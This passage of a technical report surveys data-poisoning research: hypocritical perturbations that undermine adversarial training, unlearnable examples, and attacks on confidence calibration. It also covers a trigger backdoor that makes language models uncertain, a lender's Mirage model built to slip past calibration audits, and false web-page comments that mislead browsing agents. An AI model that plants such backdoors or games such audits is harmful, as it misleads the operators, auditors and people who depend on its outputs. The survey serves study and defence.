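$$\min_{\|p_i\| \le \epsilon_a} L\big(f_{\text{craft}}(x_i+p_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A hypocritical perturbation is an adversarial example in reverse. It makes an image easier to classify, while the label stays correct and the change is hard to see. It is called hypocritical because it appears to help the learner. An adversarial perturbation instead maximizes the loss that a hypocritical one minimizes, pushing each image towards a wrong label. Adversarial perturbations are the more harmful of the two against ordinary training, but the less harmful against adversarial training. The two-class Gaussian problem from the start of the report makes the reasons precise.

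### Why the defence fails in the Gaussian model

Suppose a positive input in that problem has one strong feature with mean 1 and 300 weak features with mean $\eta = 0.1$, all with standard deviation $\sigma = 1/3$. Suppose also that the attacker and the victim both perturb each feature by at most 0.2.

The robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, is right on about 99.9% of clean inputs and 99.2% of inputs under attack. The brittle classifier, which adds up all the features, is right on almost 100% of clean inputs but at most 0.13% of those under attack.

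The table shows the feature means of a positive training input. In the last two columns, the victim's search has lowered every feature by 0.2, as it would against a classifier that gives each feature a positive weight.

| Training data | Strong mean | Weak mean | Strong mean after the search | Weak mean after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
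| Hypocritical perturbation | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With clean data, the search for adversarial perturbations makes the weak features point to the wrong class, so giving them positive weight does harm. Negative weight also does harm, because the search then pushes the features up instead. The best choice is to give them zero weight, so adversarial training produces the robust classifier.

An adversarial perturbation doesn't change this outcome. It pushes the weak features further in a direction the search could already push them, and the strong feature still has a positive mean after both shifts. Tao and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the victim obtains the robust classifier whenever the perturbation is at least $\eta/2$ and less than 1/2.

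The hypocritical perturbation raises every mean by 0.2 and the search lowers it by 0.2, so the two cancel exactly. The victim in effect trains on the original clean data with no adversary present, and gets the classifier that ordinary training would have produced. By the paper's second theorem, adversarial training with a budget equal to the attacker's returns this brittle classifier, which has at most 0.13% accuracy under attack in this example.

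A victim who tests on data from the same source could easily miss the failure. On held-out poisoned inputs, an attack of 0.2 brings the means back to 1.0 and 0.1, so the brittle classifier appears almost perfectly robust. Wang, Liu and Gao reach a related conclusion about how robust performance carries over from training data to new data. Poisoning can lower the worst-case loss over the whole poisoned distribution, which helps explain a smaller gap between training and test performance under stability attacks. This small gap is not reassuring, because it is measured on the poisoned distribution rather than the clean one.

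### How large a budget is enough

The victim can respond by training against perturbations larger than the attacker's. In the example, a defence budget of 0.3 reduces the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to zero. The features then add only noise, and training produces the robust classifier. The third theorem gives the general rule for this problem, which is that the victim needs a budget of $\epsilon + \eta$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit. With any smaller budget, the classifier still uses every weak feature.

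How much it relies on them depends on how far the budget falls short. Under the same assumptions, the classifier's accuracy under attack is about 4% with a budget of 0.25, rises to about 66% at 0.28, and returns to 99.2% at 0.3. A victim who enlarges the budget by only half the amount needed therefore gains almost no accuracy under attack.

These three theorems cover only linear classifiers on Gaussian data. The fourth covers any model, any data distribution and any attacker with limit $\epsilon$, and it states that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let $x$ be an original training image and $x+p$ its poisoned version, with $\|p\| \le \epsilon$. Any point within $\epsilon$ of the original has the form $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, and

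$$x+\delta = (x+p) + (\delta - p), \qquad \|\delta - p\| \le \|\delta\| + \|p\| \le 2\epsilon.$$

The ball of radius $2\epsilon$ around the poisoned image therefore contains the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original. The largest loss in the bigger ball is at least as large as the largest loss in the smaller one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le 2\epsilon} L\big(f(x+p+\delta),y\big)\ \ge\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

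Summing over the training set gives the same inequality for the total loss, so a model with a low worst-case loss at $2\epsilon$ on the poisoned data must also have a low worst-case loss at $\epsilon$ on the original data, which the victim has never seen.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the victim can reach a low loss at $2\epsilon$. Suppose the limit in the Gaussian example is 0.6 instead of 0.2. The robust classifier would still be right on 88% of clean inputs under attack. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.6 towards the wrong label leaves the strong feature with a mean of 0.4, and a search with a limit of 1.2 moves that mean to −0.8. The best linear classifier then ignores every feature and guesses, so the bound still holds but applies to a useless model. For neural networks, the search also finds the worst perturbation only approximately, and low loss on training images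 doesn't guarantee low loss on test images.

### Results on image datasets

To poison CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues trained a crafting model for ten epochs (passes through the data), then optimized each image's perturbation for 100 steps with an attack budget of 8/255. They trained the crafting model adversarially, with a small budget of 2/255. This idea came from the Gaussian model, whose brittle classifier relies on features that survive perturbations smaller than $\eta$ and fail under larger ones. Of the budgets they tried for the crafting model, 2/255 produced the most harmful poison.

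The victim trained with a defence budget of 8/255, equal to the attack budget. Averaged over three runs, clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. Both changes are much larger than the variation between runs. The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

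| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned → poisoned | Accuracy under AutoAttack, unpoisoned → poisoned | Relative fall under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% | 25% |
| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% → 18.74% | 23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% → 12.53% | 32% |

Poison made with one network also worked on others. Tao and colleagues trained five architectures on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 12 to 14 points in each, while clean accuracy rose by 3 to 10. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture or starting weights.

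Unlike the attack on certified radii, which caused many new errors in the target class, this one raises clean accuracy, so the developer gets a model that looks better than expected. But it does much less damage than the theory predicts. In the Gaussian model, the poison removes all the robustness that adversarial training provides. On CIFAR-10 it removes about a quarter, and the poisoned network still has 35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Real images don't divide neatly into one strong feature and many weak ones, and the poison is only a heuristic, so a better optimized attack might do more harm.

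Tao and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned network relies more on brittle features. They took each training image, chose a random class, perturbed the image slightly until the network predicted that class, and gave the image the new label. These labels look wrong to a person, so a second network trained on the images could learn only from features that small perturbations can change. The second network labelled 27.46% of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations came from the unpoisoned network, and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned one. The poisoned network had thus learned much more informative brittle features, as the explanation requires.

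The comparison with adversarial perturbations supports the theory less clearly. These perturbations also lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 8 points on the three datasets other than CIFAR-10, although they should be harmless according to the first theorem. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still higher with them than with hypocritical perturbations on every dataset. Four earlier poisons, all designed to lower clean accuracy, left accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 between 44.79% and 47.25%, close to the 46.99% reached without poisoning.

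### What the larger budget restores, and what it costs

When the victim raised the defence budget from 8/255 to 14/255 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under AutoAttack recovered to 48.63%, slightly above the figure for clean data at the usual budget. Clean accuracy was 80.00%. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, recovered to almost 48% with budgets of 12/255 and 14/255. The best budgets were therefore 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's limit, below the factor of two that the general theorem requires.

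Changing the training images in other ways at the old budget helped much less. Blurring worked best, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 40.07%, but one automatic augmentation method lowered it slightly.

The model trained with the larger budget has clean accuracy about two points lower than an unpoisoned model and eight points lower than the poisoned model it replaces. A developer who doesn't know about the poison would see the eight-point drop and might well conclude that the larger budget had made the model worse.

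Choosing the budget is also difficult. The developer must either guess the attacker's limit or train many models and compare them, and adversarial training is already slow. The comparison needs clean test images, since robustness measured on poisoned ones can be misleading. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that poisons against ordinary accuracy gradually lose their effect as the training radius grows, but that training at a large radius lowers test accuracy even when the data are clean. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for mislabelled poison, using a simplified model of a network. Adversarial training weakens the poison by making the model less sensitive to changes in the poison's direction.

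Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on larger images, even without poisoning. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-layer network on ImageNet whose validation accuracy falls from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training. Tao and colleagues' remedy works on CIFAR-10 with a two-point loss of clean accuracy, but that figure may be a poor guide to the loss on datasets like ImageNet.

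### The attacker needs most of the training set

In all these results the attacker perturbs every training image, but Tao and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean images from CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20, which was 50.63% when all the data were clean and 37.61% when all were poisoned. The last column shows the accuracy the victim would have reached by discarding the poisoned images.

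| Clean share of the training set | Training on clean and poisoned images | Training on the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.51% | 30.65% |
| 20% | 43.66% | 37.99% |
| 40% | 46.98% | 44.95% |
| 60% | 49.20% | 47.17% |
| 80% | 50.56% | 49.78% |

When 80% of the training data is clean, the attack has no discernible effect on robust accuracy (50.56% versus 50.63%). When 60% is clean, the attacker controls 20,000 of the 50,000 images and lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 points. An outsider who plants a few images on the web could not do noticeable harm this way.

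The last column also weakens the case for a publisher poisoning its own data to stop competitors from building robust models. A competitor that trains only on its own 5,000 clean images reaches 30.65%. Adding the publisher's 45,000 poisoned images raises this to 41.51%, though clean images would help more. The attack does the most harm to a victim who has no other data.

An attacker who controls less data might target a single input. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) design an attack that alters a small fraction of the training images to change the label the trained model gives one chosen test image. They adapt the gradient-matching method of *Witches' Brew*. Because the victim will train on perturbed versions of the poisoned images, they compute the poison's gradient on those versions, using an adversarially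 trained stand-in network.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the poison can change the label of the unperturbed target only if the attack budget exceeds the defence budget, but that any attack budget might be enough to change the label of a slightly perturbed target. In the second case, the model would still label the clean target correctly, and the poisoning would be a stability attack on one input, similar to Mehra and colleagues' attack on the certified radii of single bird pictures. Zhang and colleagues establish only that such an attack is possible in principle, and the attacker would also have to perturb the target after deployment.

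### Poisons that make adversarially trained models inaccurate

Researchers have separately tried to lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, usually to protect data. People who publish photographs add noise to them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call the altered photographs unlearnable examples. Adversarial training defeats the early versions, so researchers later looked for noise that still works against it.

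One approach gives the poison a larger perturbation budget than the victim uses in adversarial training. According to Tao and colleagues, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) greatly lowers clean accuracy in this setting. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) uses an attack budget of 32/255 against defence budgets such as 8/255 and 16/255. Perturbations as large as 32/255 are easier to see.

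Tao and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' method, which was designed to destroy accuracy, with both budgets at 8/255. The poison instead raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 85.63% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 33.09%, so it acted as a stability attack. Its effect was nearly the same as that of a refined version of the hypocritical perturbation (32.79% under AutoAttack), but it took over 22 hours to produce, compared with 36 minutes for the hypocritical one.

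The effect of the hypocritical perturbation also depends on the victim's defence budget. Under ordinary training, where the budget is zero, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.23% to 75.92%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, and at 14/255 most of the harm was gone. One explanation, which Wang, Liu and Gao cite for stability attacks generally, is that the poison adds features that are easy to learn but absent from clean images. If the defence budget is too small to disrupt these features, the model learns to depend on them and then makes errors on clean test images. An ordinary model trained on the same data could warn the victim of a stability attack, because it would be 18 points less accurate than expected, but few developers would have a reason to train one.

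Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, studied why robust unlearnable examples remain effective under adversarial training. The method of Fu and colleagues uses adversarial perturbations in training both the noise and the network that creates it. Liu and colleagues found that only the network's robustness contributed, and that training the noise without adversarial perturbations improved the result. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that a slightly robust crafting model helps. Fowl and colleagues had tried robust crafting models without success, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the Fowl group's use of adversarial instead of hypocritical perturbations.

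By 2023 most researchers accepted that poison could hardly hurt the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained model unless the poison's perturbation budget exceeded the one used in training. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* With both budgets at 8/255, their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31%, about seven times the drop from earlier methods and the same as discarding 83% of the training data.

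Wen and colleagues' method makes different classes share features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions, both of which work in a network's internal representation of the images, where each class has a centre. One pushes every image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. This damages the features that adversarial training depends on, whereas a hypocritical perturbation leaves those features intact and makes the model more likely to rely on brittle ones. An ordinary test on clean images would reveal the loss of accuracy that Wen and colleagues cause, but not the loss of robustness that Tao and colleagues cause.

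A victim with some clean data can undo much of the damage from at least one poison that targets accuracy. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training set. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. This doesn't show that fine-tuning would restore lost robustness, because a network can recover its clean accuracy by using brittle features again.

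### Making ordinary models more fragile

A model that fails under a worst-case change of 8/255 may still cope with smaller changes or random noise, and an attacker could take that away too. Tao and colleagues regarded a stability attack on ordinary training as pointless because such models already score 0% under PGD-20, but *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) targets the robustness that remains. The attack aims to produce a model that behaves normally in training and validation but fails on slightly noisy inputs in use, such as images from a car's camera in fog or rain.

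Their method increases the curvature of the loss around each training image. For a small change $h$ to an image $x$,

$$L(x+h) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^\top h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H h,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels (not the parameters, as in the attacker's gradient formula). If the entries of $H$ are large, the loss can be low at $x$ itself and rise steeply nearby. He and colleagues alternate between two steps. They train a network to have low loss on both the clean and the poisoned images, then adjust the perturbations to minimize

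$$L\big(f_\theta(x+p),y\big) - \operatorname{tr}(H^\top H).$$

The trace is the sum of the squared entries of $H$, so subtracting it rewards high curvature. Computing the full Hessian took about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying $H$ by a single unit vector takes about 0.008 seconds and gives a lower bound on the size of $H$, so the attack maximizes that bound instead.

In an illustration, He and colleagues added random noise to one image 1,000 times. The loss mostly changed by 0 to 2 for a clean model and by 0 to 8 for the poisoned model. One image is weak evidence, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label, but the test does show that the poisoned model is fragile to noise that nobody had optimized. The attacker has access to the entire training set, as in Tao and colleagues' main experiments.

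## Distorting confidence while leaving the predicted label unchanged

A classifier usually computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. The probability of that label is the model's confidence. Many systems act on confident predictions automatically and pass the rest to a person, so an attacker who can shift the confidence can change how a case is handled without changing its label. In the clearest demonstrations, the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data.

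### Calibration and expected calibration error

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence suggests, and an underconfident one is right more often.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ test predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

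$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in the $m$-th bin, so a bin with more predictions counts for more.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, gets 900 right, and gives the same confidence every time. The operator acts on predictions with confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person.

| Confidence | Calibration error | Cases sent to a person | Consequence |
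|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | None | 100 errors pass, as the operator expects |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | None | 100 errors pass, but the operator expects 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | All 1,000 | A person reviews 900 correct predictions |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. Overconfidence also affects people who see the confidence score. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites user studies in which people relied more on a model that reported high confidence, and a few confident errors damaged their trust.

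Confidence values can have zero calibration error and still not help an operator find the model's errors. Suppose the model instead gives 800 predictions a confidence of 0.95, with 760 correct, and the other 200 a confidence of 0.70, with 140 correct. Accuracy is still 90% and the calibration error is still zero, but the operator's rule now sends the 200 less confident cases to a person, who can catch 60 of the 100 errors. If an attacker replaced both confidence values with 0.90, accuracy and calibration error would stay the same, but no cases would go to a person and all 100 errors would be missed.

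The Brier score detects this change, rising from 0.080 to 0.090 in the example. This version of the score, used in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

### Why confidence can change while the label stays the same

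A neural network first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities. If every logit is multiplied by the same positive factor $a$, the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a z_k}}{\sum_j e^{a z_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{a(z_i - z_j)}.$$

For any positive $a$, the ratio is above 1 whenever $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$, so the label with the largest logit always has the highest probability, but that probability changes with $a$. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.84 at $a = 1$, 0.98 at $a = 2$ and 0.48 at $a = 0.25$. As $a$ approaches zero, the confidence falls towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels.

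Developers use the same operation to repair calibration. In temperature scaling, they choose the factor that minimizes loss on the calibration set. For example, a two-class model might have the same gap between its logits on every input and be right on 90 of 100 calibration examples. The loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the share of labels that match its predictions, which is 0.90. If an attacker switches the labels of 20 examples that the model gets right, only 70 match, and the developer sets the confidence to 0.70. Every future case then falls below the operator's threshold of 0.8, although the network and its predicted labels are unchanged. A developer who measured calibration on the poisoned examples would find an error of zero.

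This calculation assumes that nobody notices 20 wrong labels among 100 and that the attack shifts all the confidence scores together. An attacker who controls training can instead choose which inputs to affect.

### A backdoor that makes language models uncertain

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that raises a language model's uncertainty about its answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question in their main tests had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". The model's uncertainty depends on how evenly it spreads probability over the option letters.

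The attacker takes 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four datasets, and records the clean model's answer to each. Fine-tuning uses these as the correct answers, which helps preserve the model's behaviour. The attacker adds a trigger to half the examples. The trigger can be a short string inserted before the final "Answer:", the phrase "The answer is" in place of that word, or instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style. A user could easily type the second trigger by accident.

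The attacker then fine-tunes the model to minimize

$$\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{\text{trigger}})\big) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x).$$

The first term measures how far the model's answer distribution $P$ on a triggered question is from a nearly uniform distribution $U$. The second rewards the model for keeping the recorded answer $y$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. An exactly uniform $U$ would have no top answer, so Zeng and colleagues' code gives $y$ slightly more probability than the other options. With six options, $U$ might assign 0.20 to $y$ and 0.16 to each of the others.

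They tested four models on a fifth dataset, on prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and on four-option medical exam questions. The table shows the results for the inserted string.

| Model | Attack success | Accuracy, without → with trigger | Success with step-by-step prompt | Success on medical questions | Medical accuracy, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% → 59.4% |
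| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 60.0% → 53.2% | 100% | 98.7% | 63.8% → 49.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 74.6% → 63.4% | 76.8% | 57.2% | 46.5% → 44.4% |
| Yi 34B | 97.2% | 73.8% → 76.8% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 60.9% → 57.3% |

The other two triggers also succeeded every time on the three smaller models, and in 96.4% and 93.6% of cases on Yi. On Qwen2, the attack's success rate levelled off after about 1,000 training steps. Zeng and colleagues equate this to half a pass through the data, so fewer than 2,000 questions might be enough.

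### What a success rate of 100% means

Zeng and colleagues count the attack as successful on a question if the model is more uncertain with the trigger than without it. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 therefore counts as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.20. A success rate of 100% shows that the trigger reliably raises uncertainty, but not by how much. The paper illustrates some large changes but does not report the expected calibration error. If Mistral's confidence reached the target of 0.20 on every triggered question, its accuracy of 63.4% would imply an error of about 0.43.

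The low rates are also hard to interpret. A trigger that moved uncertainty up or down at random would raise it on about half the questions, so Mistral's 57.2% on medical questions could reflect a weak effect. Zeng and colleagues also measure uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set and report the lower of the two success rates. Ties in set size count as failures, so a trigger with random effects would score below 50% on that measure.

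The paper describes the model's top answer as unchanged, but its accuracy figures contradict this for some models. With the inserted string, Mistral's accuracy falls by 11.2 points and Qwen2's by 6.8 (14.8 on medical questions). Yi's accuracy rises by 3 points, so at least 3% of its answers changed too. This may happen because the target is nearly uniform. If the original answer leads by only a few percentage points, a small fitting error can put another option on top. The other two triggers do less harm, lowering Mistral's accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

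None of these losses would appear in a test on ordinary questions. Zeng and colleagues report that the backdoored models are about as accurate as the originals when the trigger is absent.

The paper tests three defences, all on Mistral with the inserted string. Fine-tuning on 2,000 new, clean questions left the success rate at 100%, perhaps because none contained the trigger, so nothing trained the model to respond to it differently. ONION, which deletes words that are improbable according to another language model, reduced the rate only to 98%. It would probably do even less against "The answer is", which contains no improbable words. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced the rate to 76.8%, but the paper does not give the pruned model's accuracy. Because any rise in uncertainty counts as a success, a defence could have made the effect much smaller without lowering the rate.

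This attacker controls the training loss as well as the data. The first loss term specifies the probabilities the model should output, and a victim who fine-tuned on the same questions with an ordinary loss would not include that term. The threat is realistic for someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from an untrusted supplier, but less so for someone who trains on questions from outside contributors.

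### Uncertainty planted by a model's owner

A model's owner can use the same idea without a trigger. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model correctly predicts that these people will repay, but reports low confidence. The lender then calls their cases uncertain and sends them through a long review or asks for more documents until some give up, which a regulator who only counts rejections would not notice.

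The attack, called Mirage, starts from a normally trained and calibrated model. The owner chooses a region of inputs, such as applicants of a certain age and income, and fine-tunes the model with two different losses. Outside the region, the model minimizes the usual classification loss. Inside it, the model learns to match the distribution

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell \mid x,y) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell = y,\\[2pt] \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell \neq y,\end{cases}$$

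where $C$ is the number of labels and $y$ is the correct one. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model should give the correct label 0.6 and the other 0.4. The correct label always leads by $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the confidence further but leaves less room for error.

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on image and tabular data. The targeted regions were willows in CIFAR-100, white men in a set of face photographs labelled by age, borrowers under 35 with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans, and married people in professional jobs in a census dataset. The last column gives the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin where Mirage was meant to place the targeted inputs.

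| Data | Share targeted | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy in targeted region | Calibration error | Gap in targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Census | 8.4% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |

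Accuracy barely changed, even in the targeted region. This is much stronger evidence of intact accuracy than Zeng and colleagues provide. Accuracy probably held up partly because the correct label had a lead of 0.10 to 0.20 here, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

The CIFAR-100 result suggests that Mirage was less selective than intended. Changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can raise the expected calibration error by at most 0.02, but the reported error rose by 0.116. Confidence must therefore have shifted on other images too, unless Rabanser and colleagues measured the error on a sample with a larger share of willows. A perfectly selective attack on such a small group would barely change the overall calibration error, so the gap in a single bin is the better warning sign.

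### Checking the owner's confidence scores

The proposed defence, Confidential Guardian, checks every bin without revealing the model to the auditor. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The owner first commits to a model, so that it cannot later swap in another one. For each labelled reference example the auditor supplies, the owner proves that the committed model produced the probabilities. The owner then proves that the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin is below the auditor's limit.

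Rabanser and colleagues show how to add neurons that recognize a chosen region of inputs and change the logits only there. The network still computes its misleading confidence scores correctly, so a proof of correct computation would not reveal the manipulation. An auditor also has to compare the scores with the true labels.

The check can miss the attack if the reference examples include few people from the targeted group, because the bins then look normal. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed such examples. The check can also fail when the targeted group shares a bin with many cases that are truly uncertain. Suppose a bin holds 900 ordinary predictions with 60% confidence, of which 540 are correct, and 100 targeted ones with the same confidence, of which 93 are correct. The bin's accuracy is 63.3%, only 3.3 points above its confidence, so the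 model passes if the limit is 5 points. Calculating the gap separately for each group would expose the attack, but only if the auditor knows which groups to compare.

A failed check does not prove dishonesty either, because a model can be badly calibrated without any tampering. Emde and colleagues measured a calibration error of 20.7% for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary one. Nobody had tampered with the adversarially trained network, but its error was higher than that of any Mirage model in the table. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further.

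Computing time limits the method's use on large models. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the credit model and 0.73 seconds for the census model. The estimate for the face model is 333 seconds per picture, so 1,000 pictures would take almost four days.

### How far an attacker can get with data alone

A contributor of training data can't add a loss term, but can influence confidence through the labels. Suppose many training examples look the same to the model, and a share $r_c$ of them has label $c$. The ordinary classification loss is lowest when the model gives each label $c$ a probability of $r_c$, so contradictory labels lower the model's confidence.

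In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) lower the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen label to hide a backdoor, changing only the dataset. An ordinary backdoor attack gives every triggered example the chosen label, so the model becomes almost certain of that label whenever the trigger is present. Several defences check for this unusual certainty. In a two-class task, Peng and colleagues instead aim to give the chosen label to about 60% of triggered examples, so that the model assigns it only a slightly higher probability than the other label.

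The attacker adjusts the relabelling probability $p$ for each image. If a clean model already gives the chosen label a probability of $\alpha$, then relabelling with probability $p$ should raise it to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p$. To reach 0.6, the attacker relabels an image with probability 0.6 if $\alpha = 0$, but only 0.2 if $\alpha = 0.5$. The attacker can also plant several triggers and choose how many to use. For an image with $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 0.6$, the predicted probability is 0.6 with one trigger, 0.84 with two and about 0.94 with three.

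This gives the attacker control over confidence using data alone, but the aim is still to make the model output a wrong label. One could reverse the method in a two-class task by keeping the correct label on 60% of triggered examples and giving the other 40% the wrong label. The model should then stay correct but become unsure. Matching the target of 0.20 in the six-option example would require wrong labels on 80% of triggered examples. Like the random labels in Lorenz and colleagues' backdoor, these would be easy to notice. The correct label must also stay ahead of every other label, or accuracy on triggered inputs collapses, as it did in that attack. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect that an owner could produce artificial uncertainty by flipping labels or adding noise to the data, but that this would be harder to tune and might lower accuracy.

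The closest published attack that uses only clean-label data and no trigger raises confidence on a single input. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*. They are a different group from the one behind the language-model backdoor. The attack targets an out-of-domain input, one unlike anything the model should classify, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit reader. A good model has low confidence in any label for such an input, so the system rejects it. The poison creates a region of false high confidence around the target, so the system accepts it. The attack worked on image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation, and the paper reports no loss of overall performance. An ordinary test set contains no out-of-domain inputs, so accuracy and calibration error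 measured on it would not reveal the change.

No published attack appears to raise calibration error across a whole test set by altering training data alone, without a trigger, while leaving the predicted labels unchanged. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* has a similar aim but targets prediction sets instead of confidence scores. The lack of examples may only mean that few people have tried. The bilevel template does not rule out such an attack, since an attacker could use calibration error as the objective $J$ and add a term that preserves accuracy.

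### Attacks that change the input instead of the training data

Most research on attacking confidence uses test-time attacks, which perturb inputs after deployment and leave the training data alone. In one such attack, Emde and colleagues changed each pixel value in ImageNet pictures by at most 2/255 while keeping the predicted label the same. This raised an ordinary network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

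Obadinma and colleagues study four versions, which lower confidence, raise it, randomize it, or make it as misleading as possible. The last gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every correct one a confidence close to $1/K$. If accuracy is $q$, the calibration error approaches

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

or 0.91 for a ten-class model with 90% accuracy. To do this, the attacker must know which predictions are correct and be able to perturb each input separately. A poisoner usually can do neither. On the other hand, a test-time attacker must intervene again for every new input, while a poisoned model keeps its false confidence.

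Adversarial training reduces this threat. Emde and colleagues found that their strongest attack of the same size raised an adversarially trained network's error from 9.0% to 13.5%. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) that such training narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce by perturbing an input. Tao and colleagues' poison partly undoes the benefit of adversarial training, so it might also make confidence easier to manipulate at test time, but they did not measure this.

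Language models can also express their confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure." *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that altering prompts or appending strings of optimized tokens can lower this confidence. The attacks sometimes change the answers as well.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that choose actions in a web browser and return a probability with each choice. On 1,440 test tasks, the models were right 91.0% of the time and had an average calibration error of 2.6%. Inserting a false comment into the web page raised the calibration error to about 36%, mainly by causing confident wrong choices. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of the new wrong choices had confidence of at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have let them through. Unlike Mirage, this attack changes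 the models' choices, so testing accuracy on the altered pages would reveal it.

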